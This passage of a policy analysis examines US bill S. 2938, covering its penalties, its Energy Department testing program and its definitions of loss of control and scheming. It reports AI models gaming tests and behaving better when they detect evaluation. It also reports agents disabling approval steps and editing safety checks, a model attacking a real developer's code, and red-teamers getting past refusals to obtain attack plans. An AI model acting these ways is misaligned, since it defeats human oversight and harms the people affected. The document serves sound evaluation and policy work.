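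The first part of this seems right, because a company that must give the government its most valuable property or stop selling its product is regulated in any ordinary sense, whatever the sponsors call it. The regulation is limited, though, because the company does not have to change the product.

Coyle's prediction is less well supported. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and the absence of a ban does not provide it. To set safety standards for AI models, the Department would need a new law or authority under an existing one. However, it would send Congress proposals for such a law every year, and by the time one passed it would have the staff and data to carry it out. MIRI's analyst expects roughly the same outcome as Coyle but welcomes it, and listed a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones" on AI development and a proof of concept for mandatory evaluation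 among the bill's benefits.

Reason objected that this bill and a liability bill Hawley introduced the same week would make companies spend time and resources "bubble-wrapping their tools" rather than keeping America ahead in AI. This objection fits the liability bill better, because fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to make its product more cautious. Under S. 2938, the main burdens would be gathering the materials, working with the testers, and possibly waiting for them. The size of these burdens depends a great deal on what the Secretary requests and on what "participate" means.

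### From a refusal to a fine

The bill sets no time limit for answering a request, so the Secretary would have to choose one. Suppose the Secretary asks a developer for the weights of a new model by 1 June. The developer refuses and releases the model the same day. It keeps refusing until 1 July, when it hands over the weights.

The developer has been out of compliance for 30 days, so the fine is at least $30 million. It violated subsection (a) by withholding the weights and subsection (b) by deploying while it withheld them. Subsection (c) applies to a person who violates "(a) or (b)", and it is unclear whether violating both doubles the daily fine. If it does, the minimum is $60 million.

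The total then depends on when the company releases the model, as three versions of the example show.

| What the developer does during the 30 days | Days in breach of (a) | Days in breach of (b) | Minimum if the fines do not add up | Minimum if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and releases the same day | 30 | 30 | $30 million | $60 million |
| Refuses, then releases ten days later | 30 | 20 | $30 million | $50 million |
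| Refuses and releases nothing | 30 | 0 | $30 million | $30 million |

In the last case the developer owes $30 million without having released anything. Nextgov and Reason described the fine as a penalty for deploying, which leaves out developers that are fined before they release anything. Biometric Update correctly reported a minimum of $1 million a day for violating either the duty to participate or the bar on deployment.

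Days of deployment would be harder to count for an open-weight release. A company that sells access over the internet deploys its model on every day it provides that access. But if a company publishes the weights on 1 June and takes them down on 2 June, it may have deployed the model on only one or two days, although thousands of people could still have copies. The breach of (a) would continue until the company gave the Department the weights, even though anyone with a copy could supply them by then.

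Once the developer complies on 1 July, it can keep selling the model. Section 4 does not require it to withdraw a model it released unlawfully or to give up the money it made in June.

At a minimum of $1 million a day, a full year out of compliance would cost at least $365 million. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. The minimum fine for a year would be a little under 2% of that. If a new model brought in more than 2% of the company's revenue, OpenAI would lose more money by keeping it off the market than by paying the minimum fine.

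The minimum fine is probably too small to stop the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business, although Biometric Update thought the fine was "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies" and would probably stop them. But the bill sets no maximum, so a judge could impose far more, and that prospect may well deter a company more than the minimum does. A large company would also have other reasons not to defy a federal law openly, such as its government contracts. The minimum is much harsher on a small developer, since a startup with $50 million in the bank would run out of money in 50 days.

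### Trade secrets and weights in government hands

Developers that comply take a different risk, because S. 2938 does not protect the information it compels them to share with the Department. Manchin and Murkowski's 2024 act would have protected information that companies chose to share. Coyle observed that nothing in S. 2938 would limit the Department's ability to pass the information on, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records.

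That is true of the bill, but other laws would still apply. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified records from mandatory disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A rival probably could not get a developer's weights by filing a records request.

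These laws do less to control what happens inside the government. The bill does not restrict the Department to using the weights for tests, so it might run the model for its own research, or share a copy with an intelligence agency. Section 5 also provides for independent third-party assessments, and the bill does not specify what the outside assessors may see or keep. Nor does it require the Department to delete the weights when the tests are over, or when the program ends. (Making release conditional on handing over such property also raises constitutional doubts, under the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's limits on taking private property.)

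Theft may be the bigger worry. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Each extra copy gives a foreign intelligence service another place to steal it from. A theft would endanger people other than the developer, because the thieves could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A program holding the weights of several companies' best models would be an especially attractive target.

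The Department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets and would presumably keep weights on classified computers. But the bill only requires it to offer classified testing, and sets no security standard for storing anything. The Secretary could reduce the risk by testing some models on the developers' own machines, since the bill allows but does not require her to request weights. A developer could then watch the tests, which would make it harder to catch a company that had prepared its model for them.

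### Mistakes, disputes and enforcement

Section 4 does not mention knowledge or intent. Suppose a developer estimates that it trained a model with 9.5×10^25 operations, concludes that the bill does not apply, and releases the model. A later audit puts the figure at 1.02×10^26. Under a literal reading, the company would owe at least $1 million for every day since the release, just as a company that lied would. Honest mistakes of this kind are likely because it is unclear which operations count.

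Hawley later outlined a separate plan in a Washington Post op-ed on 29 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. It would make companies liable for their AI agents if they designed them "in a reckless fashion". Prosecutors could also bring charges when a company knew that its agents were capable of criminal conduct and failed to create reasonable safeguards. A careful company could defend itself under either rule, but under section 4 care might make no difference, except perhaps to how far above the minimum a judge set the fine.

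The bill also has no procedure for disputing a request. A developer might argue that the weights are not "necessary to carry out the program" because the Secretary's testers could use the model online. It could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, but that law mostly covers final decisions, and a court might not treat a request for documents as final. The bill does not pause the fine during a dispute either. If the case took six months and the company lost, it would owe at least about $180 million, so it has a strong incentive to hand over the weights before disputing the request.

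The bill does not assign any official to collect the fine. The Department of Energy could report a violation, but section 4 does not authorize the Secretary to impose a penalty. By default, the Justice Department would have to bring a case, so enforcement would depend on an attorney general who answers to the president. The bill gives no role to state attorneys general or private citizens, who might otherwise have acted if the administration chose not to.

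Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied section 4 word for word into a much larger draft bill, which her office announced in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. Section 731 of the same draft, which covers liability for AI products, gives Congress a more complete model. Unlike the copied section, it lists who may sue, starting with the Attorney General, and what they may ask for, including court orders, damages and "civil penalties". Hawley and Blumenthal had apparently not filled these gaps when they pressed for a vote in September 2026, since Solender's report linked to the bill as introduced.

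### A civil or a criminal fine

The bill also leaves unclear whether the fine is civil or criminal. The phrase "shall be fined" suggests a criminal fine, since federal statutes normally use it for crimes and refer to a "civil penalty" for other violations. But this is only a drafting habit, and section 2462 of Title 28 of the US Code, which sets the general time limit for federal penalty cases, refers to a "civil fine".

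If the fine is criminal, the offense is an "infraction", the least serious kind, because it carries no prison term under section 3559 of Title 18, the main federal criminal code. Section 3571 normally limits an organization's fine for an infraction to $10,000. It allows a larger fine if the law creating the offense specifies one, but that rule fits a law that sets a maximum, and S. 2938 sets only a minimum. The offense would also be one of the most heavily fined infractions in federal law. These oddities make it a little more likely that the sponsors intended a civil penalty or did not consider the question.

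Whether the fine is civil or criminal would affect how the government had to prove its case. In a civil case, it would usually need to show only that a violation was more likely than not. In a criminal case, it would have to prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts would probably also require some proof of what the company knew, because they generally presume that Congress does not mean to punish people for innocent mistakes.

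A jury might also have to decide how many days the violation lasted. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, an offense that carried a fine of up to $50,000 a day. The trial judge calculated the maximum fine from 762 days of violation, but the Supreme Court held that the jury had to find the facts that determined the maximum. By the same reasoning, prosecutors of the developer that kept its weights through June would probably have to prove all 30 days of violation to a jury.

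## How the Department of Energy would test the systems

Section 5(a) of S. 2938 gives the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up the program. Section 5(b) lists what the program must do, and its first five paragraphs cover the testing itself, from standardized tests to advice on containing dangerous systems. Hawley and Blumenthal gave each a single sentence and did not name any tests or set a minimum number, so the Secretary would have to design almost everything. Experience elsewhere suggests this would be much harder than the wording implies.

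### Standardized and classified tests

Under paragraph (1), the program must offer "standardized and classified testing and evaluation" to collect data on how likely a system is to be involved in an adverse AI incident, the bill's general term for the harms it covers. In a standardized test, every model performs the same tasks under the same conditions so that testers can compare the results.

DualChem, a recent example, is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for AI developers, worked on it with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They generally got half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds.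 Even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Scale withholds the questions because models pick up widely circulated tests in training, which makes high scores much less meaningful.

Classifying a test also keeps the questions out of training data and lets evaluators ask about real weapons. Experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said it was difficult to make progress on nuclear risks without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. But everyone who sees the classified parts of a test needs a security clearance, and the model has to run on computers approved for classified information. The bill's literal wording seems to require tests that are both standardized and classified, though there would seem to be little reason to classify a test of how well a model does office work.

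The Department has already run classified tests on commercial models. In April 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot that ran until February 2025.

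Test results are hard to convert into the "likelihood" that the bill calls for. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 opportunities to switch off its own monitoring, and it never does. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3%. If customers run the model a million times a day in similar situations, up to 3,000 incidents a day would be consistent with that result. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

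This also assumes that the test situations resemble real ones. For weapons, the likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, which testing a model cannot measure. The Department could report how often a model did something under stated conditions, but estimating the chance of a real incident from that would involve a lot of guesswork.

### What published evaluations took and found

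Some of the clearest published results on cyberattacks come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its staff built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that this would take people about 20 hours. AISI also uses shorter puzzles that test one skill at a time, but a model could do well on those and still fail to complete a long operation.

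In AISI's first round of tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for Claude 4.6, according to UC Today. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

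Ten attempts is a small sample. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and three with a rate from about 7% to 65%, so luck could explain some of the improvement on the first simulation. The success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a later version of a model can differ significantly from an earlier one, even if the developer has not released a new model. This matters for S. 2938 because the bill does not specify whether a developer that updates a tested model must have it tested again.

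The Decoder also noted that the newest models had saturated AISI's test environment. Once a model completes a simulation in most attempts, testers can learn little about better models from that simulation. The Department would therefore have to keep building harder tests throughout the program.

Cyberattacks are fairly easy to test because a model can carry out the whole attack in software. With biological weapons, the model gives advice and a person has to do the laboratory work, so a good test needs people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

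Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. But none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have more than doubled people's chances of success, or lowered them by about a quarter.

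So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect on completion rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. The trial is still valuable because the models helped novices much less than their high scores on written biology tests might have suggested.

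Even the scoring of a test can be contentious. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, summarizes a model's abilities as a "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then has the model attempt the same ones. If a task takes a person *t* hours, METR estimates the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

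In June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The result was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring software. Neither way of scoring is obviously right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly, and finding the bug may itself take considerable skill.

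A roughly 25-fold difference would matter a great deal to a department deciding which models were dangerous. METR also has relatively few tasks that would take a person more than a working day, so an estimate in the hundreds of hours depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. S. 2938 calls for standardized tests but does not require the Department to publish its scoring rules or to report results under more than one rule.

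### Red teams

Paragraph (2) requires testing protocols that "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques". It also calls for red teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Such a team needs people who can get around a model's safeguards and people who know the subject well enough to tell whether the model's answers would work.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, ran similar tests on a small scale in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or set off other safeguards, such as account suspensions. The investigators still got usable information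 from each in less than 12 hours of testing, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. It also said the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators used outside sources and their own knowledge to assemble the plans, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The tests do suggest that ordinary access and less than two working days can be enough, and a team meeting the bill's standard would presumably have more skill and time.

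A red team of this kind measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards so that it can see what the models can do without them, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI.

It is less clear when a red team has done enough. A team that fails to break a model in 200 hours might have succeeded with one more. The word "anticipated" makes this harder, because the Department has to guess at techniques that attackers have not yet tried. Testers could record how many hours of skilled work each successful attack took, so that they could at least tell whether a new version was harder to break than the old one.

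### Independent assessments and blind evaluations

Paragraph (3) requires the program to arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments and blind model evaluations", but only "to the extent feasible". None of the other seven activities has this qualification. A Secretary who had trouble finding outsiders with security clearances could reasonably conclude that few such assessments were feasible, but could also use the phrase as an excuse not to arrange them.

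There is a good argument for outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes President Trump's voluntary testing order of June 2026 for letting the National Security Agency both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, which leaves no one outside the agency to catch mistakes. The federation proposed using federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and do not rely on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Its objection applies equally to S. 2938, because the Energy Department would choose the tests, run them and interpret the results.

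Most of the Department's national laboratories are federally funded research centers run by contractors. They would be largely independent of the developers but hardly independent of the Department, which funds them. The bill doesn't specify which kind of independence it means.

The Department also has a potential conflict of interest. Under the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI, it signed agreements with 24 organizations, including leading AI developers (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). It might therefore have to report unfavorable test results for a model from a company that it relied on for research. Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and split it up in 1974.

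The bill leaves "blind" undefined too. It could mean that testers do not know whose model they are testing, which would guard against favoritism. It could also mean that developers do not see the questions beforehand. NIST began a testbed program in July 2026 that uses data withheld from developers, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A third possible meaning is that the model cannot tell it is being tested, which the senators may not have intended but which has become important to researchers.

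### Models that recognize tests

When an AI model recognizes an evaluation and behaves better because of it, testers learn little about how it usually behaves. An observer in a police car has the same problem measuring how fast people usually drive, because drivers slow down when they see the car.

The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025 by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, across a wide range of scenarios. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

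The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, but some of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests. Their written reasoning often included remarks that the situation was probably a test. The researchers altered the reasoning to contain more or fewer of these remarks, and found that the models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested and more when they reasoned that they were not. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 0.4%, though it is unclear by how much.

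Anthropic reported something similar in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. In about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, misbehavior increased in some cases. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

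A model's recognition that it is being tested can undermine some results more than others. A model that completes a 32-step network attack has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the attack was a test. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its operators, and these tests are central to the bill. It could also affect a test of ability if the model deliberately did badly, so a failure to show a dangerous ability would be weaker evidence than a success.

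The power to demand a model's weights would help the Department check whether the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test. With the weights, testers can examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, while testing through the developer's website shows them only the questions and answers. These methods are still immature, and a model may recognize a test in ways researchers don't know how to detect. The Department could also build tests from realistic work, but a convincing imitation of a company's network takes time to build and may need replacing once its details leak.

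### Reports to developers and advice on containment

Under paragraph (4), each participant gets a formal report that "clearly identifies evaluated risks and safety measures". The text does not specify whether these are measures the developer already has or ones the Department thinks the developer should add. It also sets no deadline, so a report could arrive months after a system's release.

Classified findings are hard to report. If the Department discovers that a model reveals a secret step in building a nuclear weapon, it cannot simply describe the problem to the engineers who would have to fix it, because they lack clearances.

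The NNSA and Anthropic found one way around this. After a year of red-teaming, the agency listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. The company tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, to avoid using real customers' conversations or nuclear secrets, and the NNSA checked the results. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct.

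Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts concerned weapons, since missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. Such conversations are rare in actual use. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned weapons and the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the harmless ones, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about a hundred to one. A test of a few hundred prompts is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool identified as harmless by looking at several flagged conversations together. Anthropic still judged that the classifier worked well. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

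This took more than a year and required the company's cooperation. A report under S. 2938 could begin the same process, but the bill does not require a developer to act on the report.

Under paragraph (5), the program would develop "recommended containment protocols, contingency planning, and mitigation strategies". Containment means keeping a system from reaching computers or people it should not have access to, for example by running it on machines with no internet connection. A contingency plan might name who can shut the system down if it escapes containment, and mitigation could include a classifier like Anthropic's.

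Other agencies have since issued similar advice without the bill. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for responding when AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov. The practices cover the response from preparation to notifying the government, and include checking that agents are contained before letting them resume work. The Energy Department could add advice about particular models. For instance, if its testers found that a model tried to copy itself only when it had access to a cloud account, they could recommend removing that access during internal use.

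### What the Department can already do

The Department has the most expertise in nuclear risks. Its document *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* says that the NNSA leads the government's safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological threats, and that the Department coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. The Department's laboratories also have the computers for testing. In 2024 they operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, though scientists already use these for other work.

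Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have used one of those machines, Frontier, to search for weaknesses in AI models by running many coordinated experiments at once, according to the lab's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. This approach would suit the bill's requirement for systematic data, which calls for many runs.

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced a more specialized facility in April, the Mjölnir testbed at Lawrence Livermore, a California laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Power companies and their suppliers can upload the AI models they use to run the grid, attack them, and measure how often each model behaves unsafely or leaks private data. In July the Department added a second testbed, Stormbreaker, for language models and AI agents.

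Stormbreaker's designers tried to address a weakness of standardized tests. Its announcement, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), points out that giving different models the same fixed tasks varies only one of several things that affect the result. Users of the testbed can keep the same model and vary its instructions or tools, or make a task harder until the model fails. This testing is close to what S. 2938 would require for critical infrastructure, but companies use the testbed voluntarily and mostly to protect the energy sector.

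The government had given Commerce the lead on most other subjects. In August 2024 the two departments signed the Department of Energy's five-year *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). Energy would lead classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and carry out some tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce would lead unclassified tests for a long list of other risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and effects on the economy and society. It would also negotiate with companies for both departments' access to their models. The agreement is not legally binding, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

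S. 2938 would move much of this work to Energy without mentioning the agreement or CAISI. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and CAISI convenes a group of federal experts who give regular feedback. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories were members when Commerce set up the group in 2024. It would be sensible for Energy and CAISI to keep working together, and the bill does not forbid it. But the bill gives only the Secretary of Energy the power to demand materials, and does not require her to share them with CAISI or consult it.

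In August 2026, NIST announced a newer agreement with the Energy Department to work together on AI for science and manufacturing. The agreement would not help much with the testing, because the announcement does not mention safety tests of commercial models.

The Department's experience therefore covers some of the bill's subjects much better than others.

| Subject | Relevant experience at the Department | Main gap |
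|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Classified tests of commercial models since 2024 | Few published results |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Some testing, and coordination with other agencies | Trials with people are slow and expensive |
| Critical infrastructure | Two testbeds for the power sector | Banks, hospitals and other sectors outside energy |
| Loss of control and scheming | Research on AI security | The 2024 agreement gave Commerce the lead on loss of control |
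| Labor markets, competition and civil liberties | No published testing program | Methods as well as staff |

The last row shows the most serious mismatch, and hiring more weapons scientists would not fix it. Testers could measure whether a model prepares tax returns as well as an accountant, but they could not tell from this whether accounting firms would dismiss people, hire fewer graduates or take on more clients. Those outcomes depend on prices and the firms' decisions, and economists would need employment data from after the release to study them. The Labor Department collects such data, but S. 2938 does not require the Secretary of Energy to consult it.

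Effects on civil liberties are similarly hard to test. A test might show that a model can identify people from photographs of a protest, but whether this erodes anyone's rights depends on who uses the model and what the law allows them to do. The Secretary could ask civil rights lawyers to write realistic scenarios and check how a model responds to each. This would be worth doing, but it would produce expert judgments rather than the likelihoods the bill calls for.

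### Ninety days and no new money

S. 2938 provides no money for the program and does not authorize future appropriations for it. Congress could still fund the program through its annual spending bills, but until it did, the Secretary would have to take money and staff from the Department's existing work, within the limits Congress sets on moving funds. The Department could not use fines to fund the program because they go to the Treasury by default, and the bill does not let it charge developers for tests.

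CAISI shows how a small budget could limit testing. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By November 2026, it had changed its name a second time, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Epoch AI had projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the bill's compute threshold by the start of 2027. If the Energy Department had CAISI's budget and divided it equally among 30 models, it could spend about $333,000 on each, including salaries, computing and any trials with human participants.

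Staffing might be harder still. The Department would compete with AI companies for engineers, and a new employee's security clearance can take months. But it has an advantage over a new agency because its laboratories already employ cleared experts in weapons and computing.

The Secretary could probably meet the 90-day deadline by appointing a director and assigning some of these experts to the program. The bill requires her only to "establish" the program by then, so testing could start later. She would likely begin with nuclear and cyber tests, for which the government already has people and methods, and leave the labor market until later. Her first recommendations to Congress would be due nine months after that deadline. The biology trial took about eight months from its first sessions to publication, not counting the time spent designing it and recruiting volunteers, so a similar trial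 could easily finish too late to inform those recommendations.

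## The harms the program must look for

The Department's testers could not estimate the likelihood of an adverse AI incident without knowing what counts as one. Section 3 of S. 2938 defines it as an incident relating to an AI system that involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk of weaponization by an adversary of the United States
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
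- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets
- scheming behavior
- an attempt to carry out any of these

The list includes both events, such as a system deceiving its operators, and risks of events, such as a "risk of weaponization", which can exist for years without anyone making a weapon. Read literally, the bill would have the program estimate the likelihood of a risk. Hawley and Blumenthal presumably meant the likelihood of weaponization itself.

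### Loss of control

The bill counts any of seven kinds of behavior as a loss-of-control scenario. Six of them have everyday examples.

| What the AI system does | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Behaves contrary to its instruction or programming | A translation tool translates a product name that it was told to leave in English |
| Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | A customer-service agent offers a bigger refund than the store's policy allows |
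| Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization | A coding agent edits a script so that updates skip the usual safety check |
| Operates beyond the scope people intended | An assistant asked to tidy one folder deletes files in another |
| Pursues goals different from those people intended | An agent told to solve customers' problems faster closes the hard cases unsolved |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent turns off the step at which a person approves each action |
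| Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | None |

Only the last item mentions harm. On a literal reading, the translation tool has entered a loss-of-control scenario, as has a system that disables its own off switch. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" implies that the first six kinds of behavior must be harmful too, but the literal reading seems more natural because each of the six makes sense without that condition.

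Read literally, the definition can also cover a refusal. Suppose a customer tells a model to write a computer virus, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to. If the customer is an "operator", which the bill does not define, the model has behaved contrary to an operator's instruction. Obeying would also fit the definition, because it would break the developer's rules.

Counting every minor failure as an incident would make the program's numbers hard to use. If a model ignores a small instruction, such as a word limit, in 2% of tasks, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Over a day of ordinary use, the likelihood of an incident would be close to 100% for every model on the market, so the Secretary could not use it to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

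The definition also groups together quite different kinds of serious misbehavior. In its hacking exercises, AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). This cheating fits the definition's items on breaking rules and exceeding the intended scope, as would an attack on a real company's servers.

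Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes less dramatic behavior that OpenAI flagged in a simulation of its own coding work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard, which looks like altering a safety constraint. In another, it scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and turning off the approval for each one, which looks like subverting oversight. Neither endangered humanity, but a company would want to know about both before giving the model access to its systems.

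Goals are the hardest item to test, because testers see what a model does and have to infer what it was trying to achieve. AISI came close to testing for goals when it checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. A model that continues might have a goal of its own, or it might be following the pattern of its earlier actions. AISI advised interpreting these results with caution.

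### Scheming

The bill defines scheming as behavior by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", including hiding "its true capabilities and objectives" and trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The definition of loss of control also covers subverting oversight, so testers could count the same event as both.

The OpenAI and Apollo Research team that trained o3 and o4-mini against deception defined scheming as secretly pursuing misaligned goals, which are goals that the system's developers or users did not intend. The bill's definition is broader because it includes secrecy but does not require a misaligned goal.

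Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran all the tests on a program when it had skipped half of them. Under the bill, this is scheming if the agent made the report to deceive its operator. Under the researchers' definition, it is scheming only if the false report served a hidden goal. The researchers could not observe goals directly, so they counted covert actions, which might well have included a false report like this one.

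The bill's definition of scheming is quite narrow in one respect, because the system must deceive its designers or operators. A model that sets up fake accounts to fool strangers is not scheming under the bill, as long as the people running it know what it is doing.

The words "to deceive" also seem to require a purpose, which can be very hard to establish. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a hacking exercise, tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. The model claimed the person was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it often inferred that the project's owner was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such files.

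The researchers then recreated the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the owner was real. The more they added, the more often the model acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it resume the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

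Järviniemi and colleagues described this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favor of finishing the task. It doesn't clearly meet either definition of scheming, because the model may not have produced its bad reasons to deceive anyone and it was pursuing the goal it had been given. But bad reasons can mislead a monitor as effectively as a lie. The researchers noted that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behavior in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning would have justified its actions. The bill's items on loss of control would cover the attack much more easily than scheming would.

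### What a narrower definition would change

Congress could require serious harm, or a real prospect of it, for every kind of loss of control. The program would then ignore mistranslated product names, and its figures for different models would be easier to compare. A developer could also predict more easily which behavior would appear in its report.

A rule that required actual harm would miss early warnings, because it would exclude nearly everything that happens in simulations, where most testing takes place. An agent that switches off an approval step in a test has harmed nobody, but one would want to know about it before the agent ran a payroll system.

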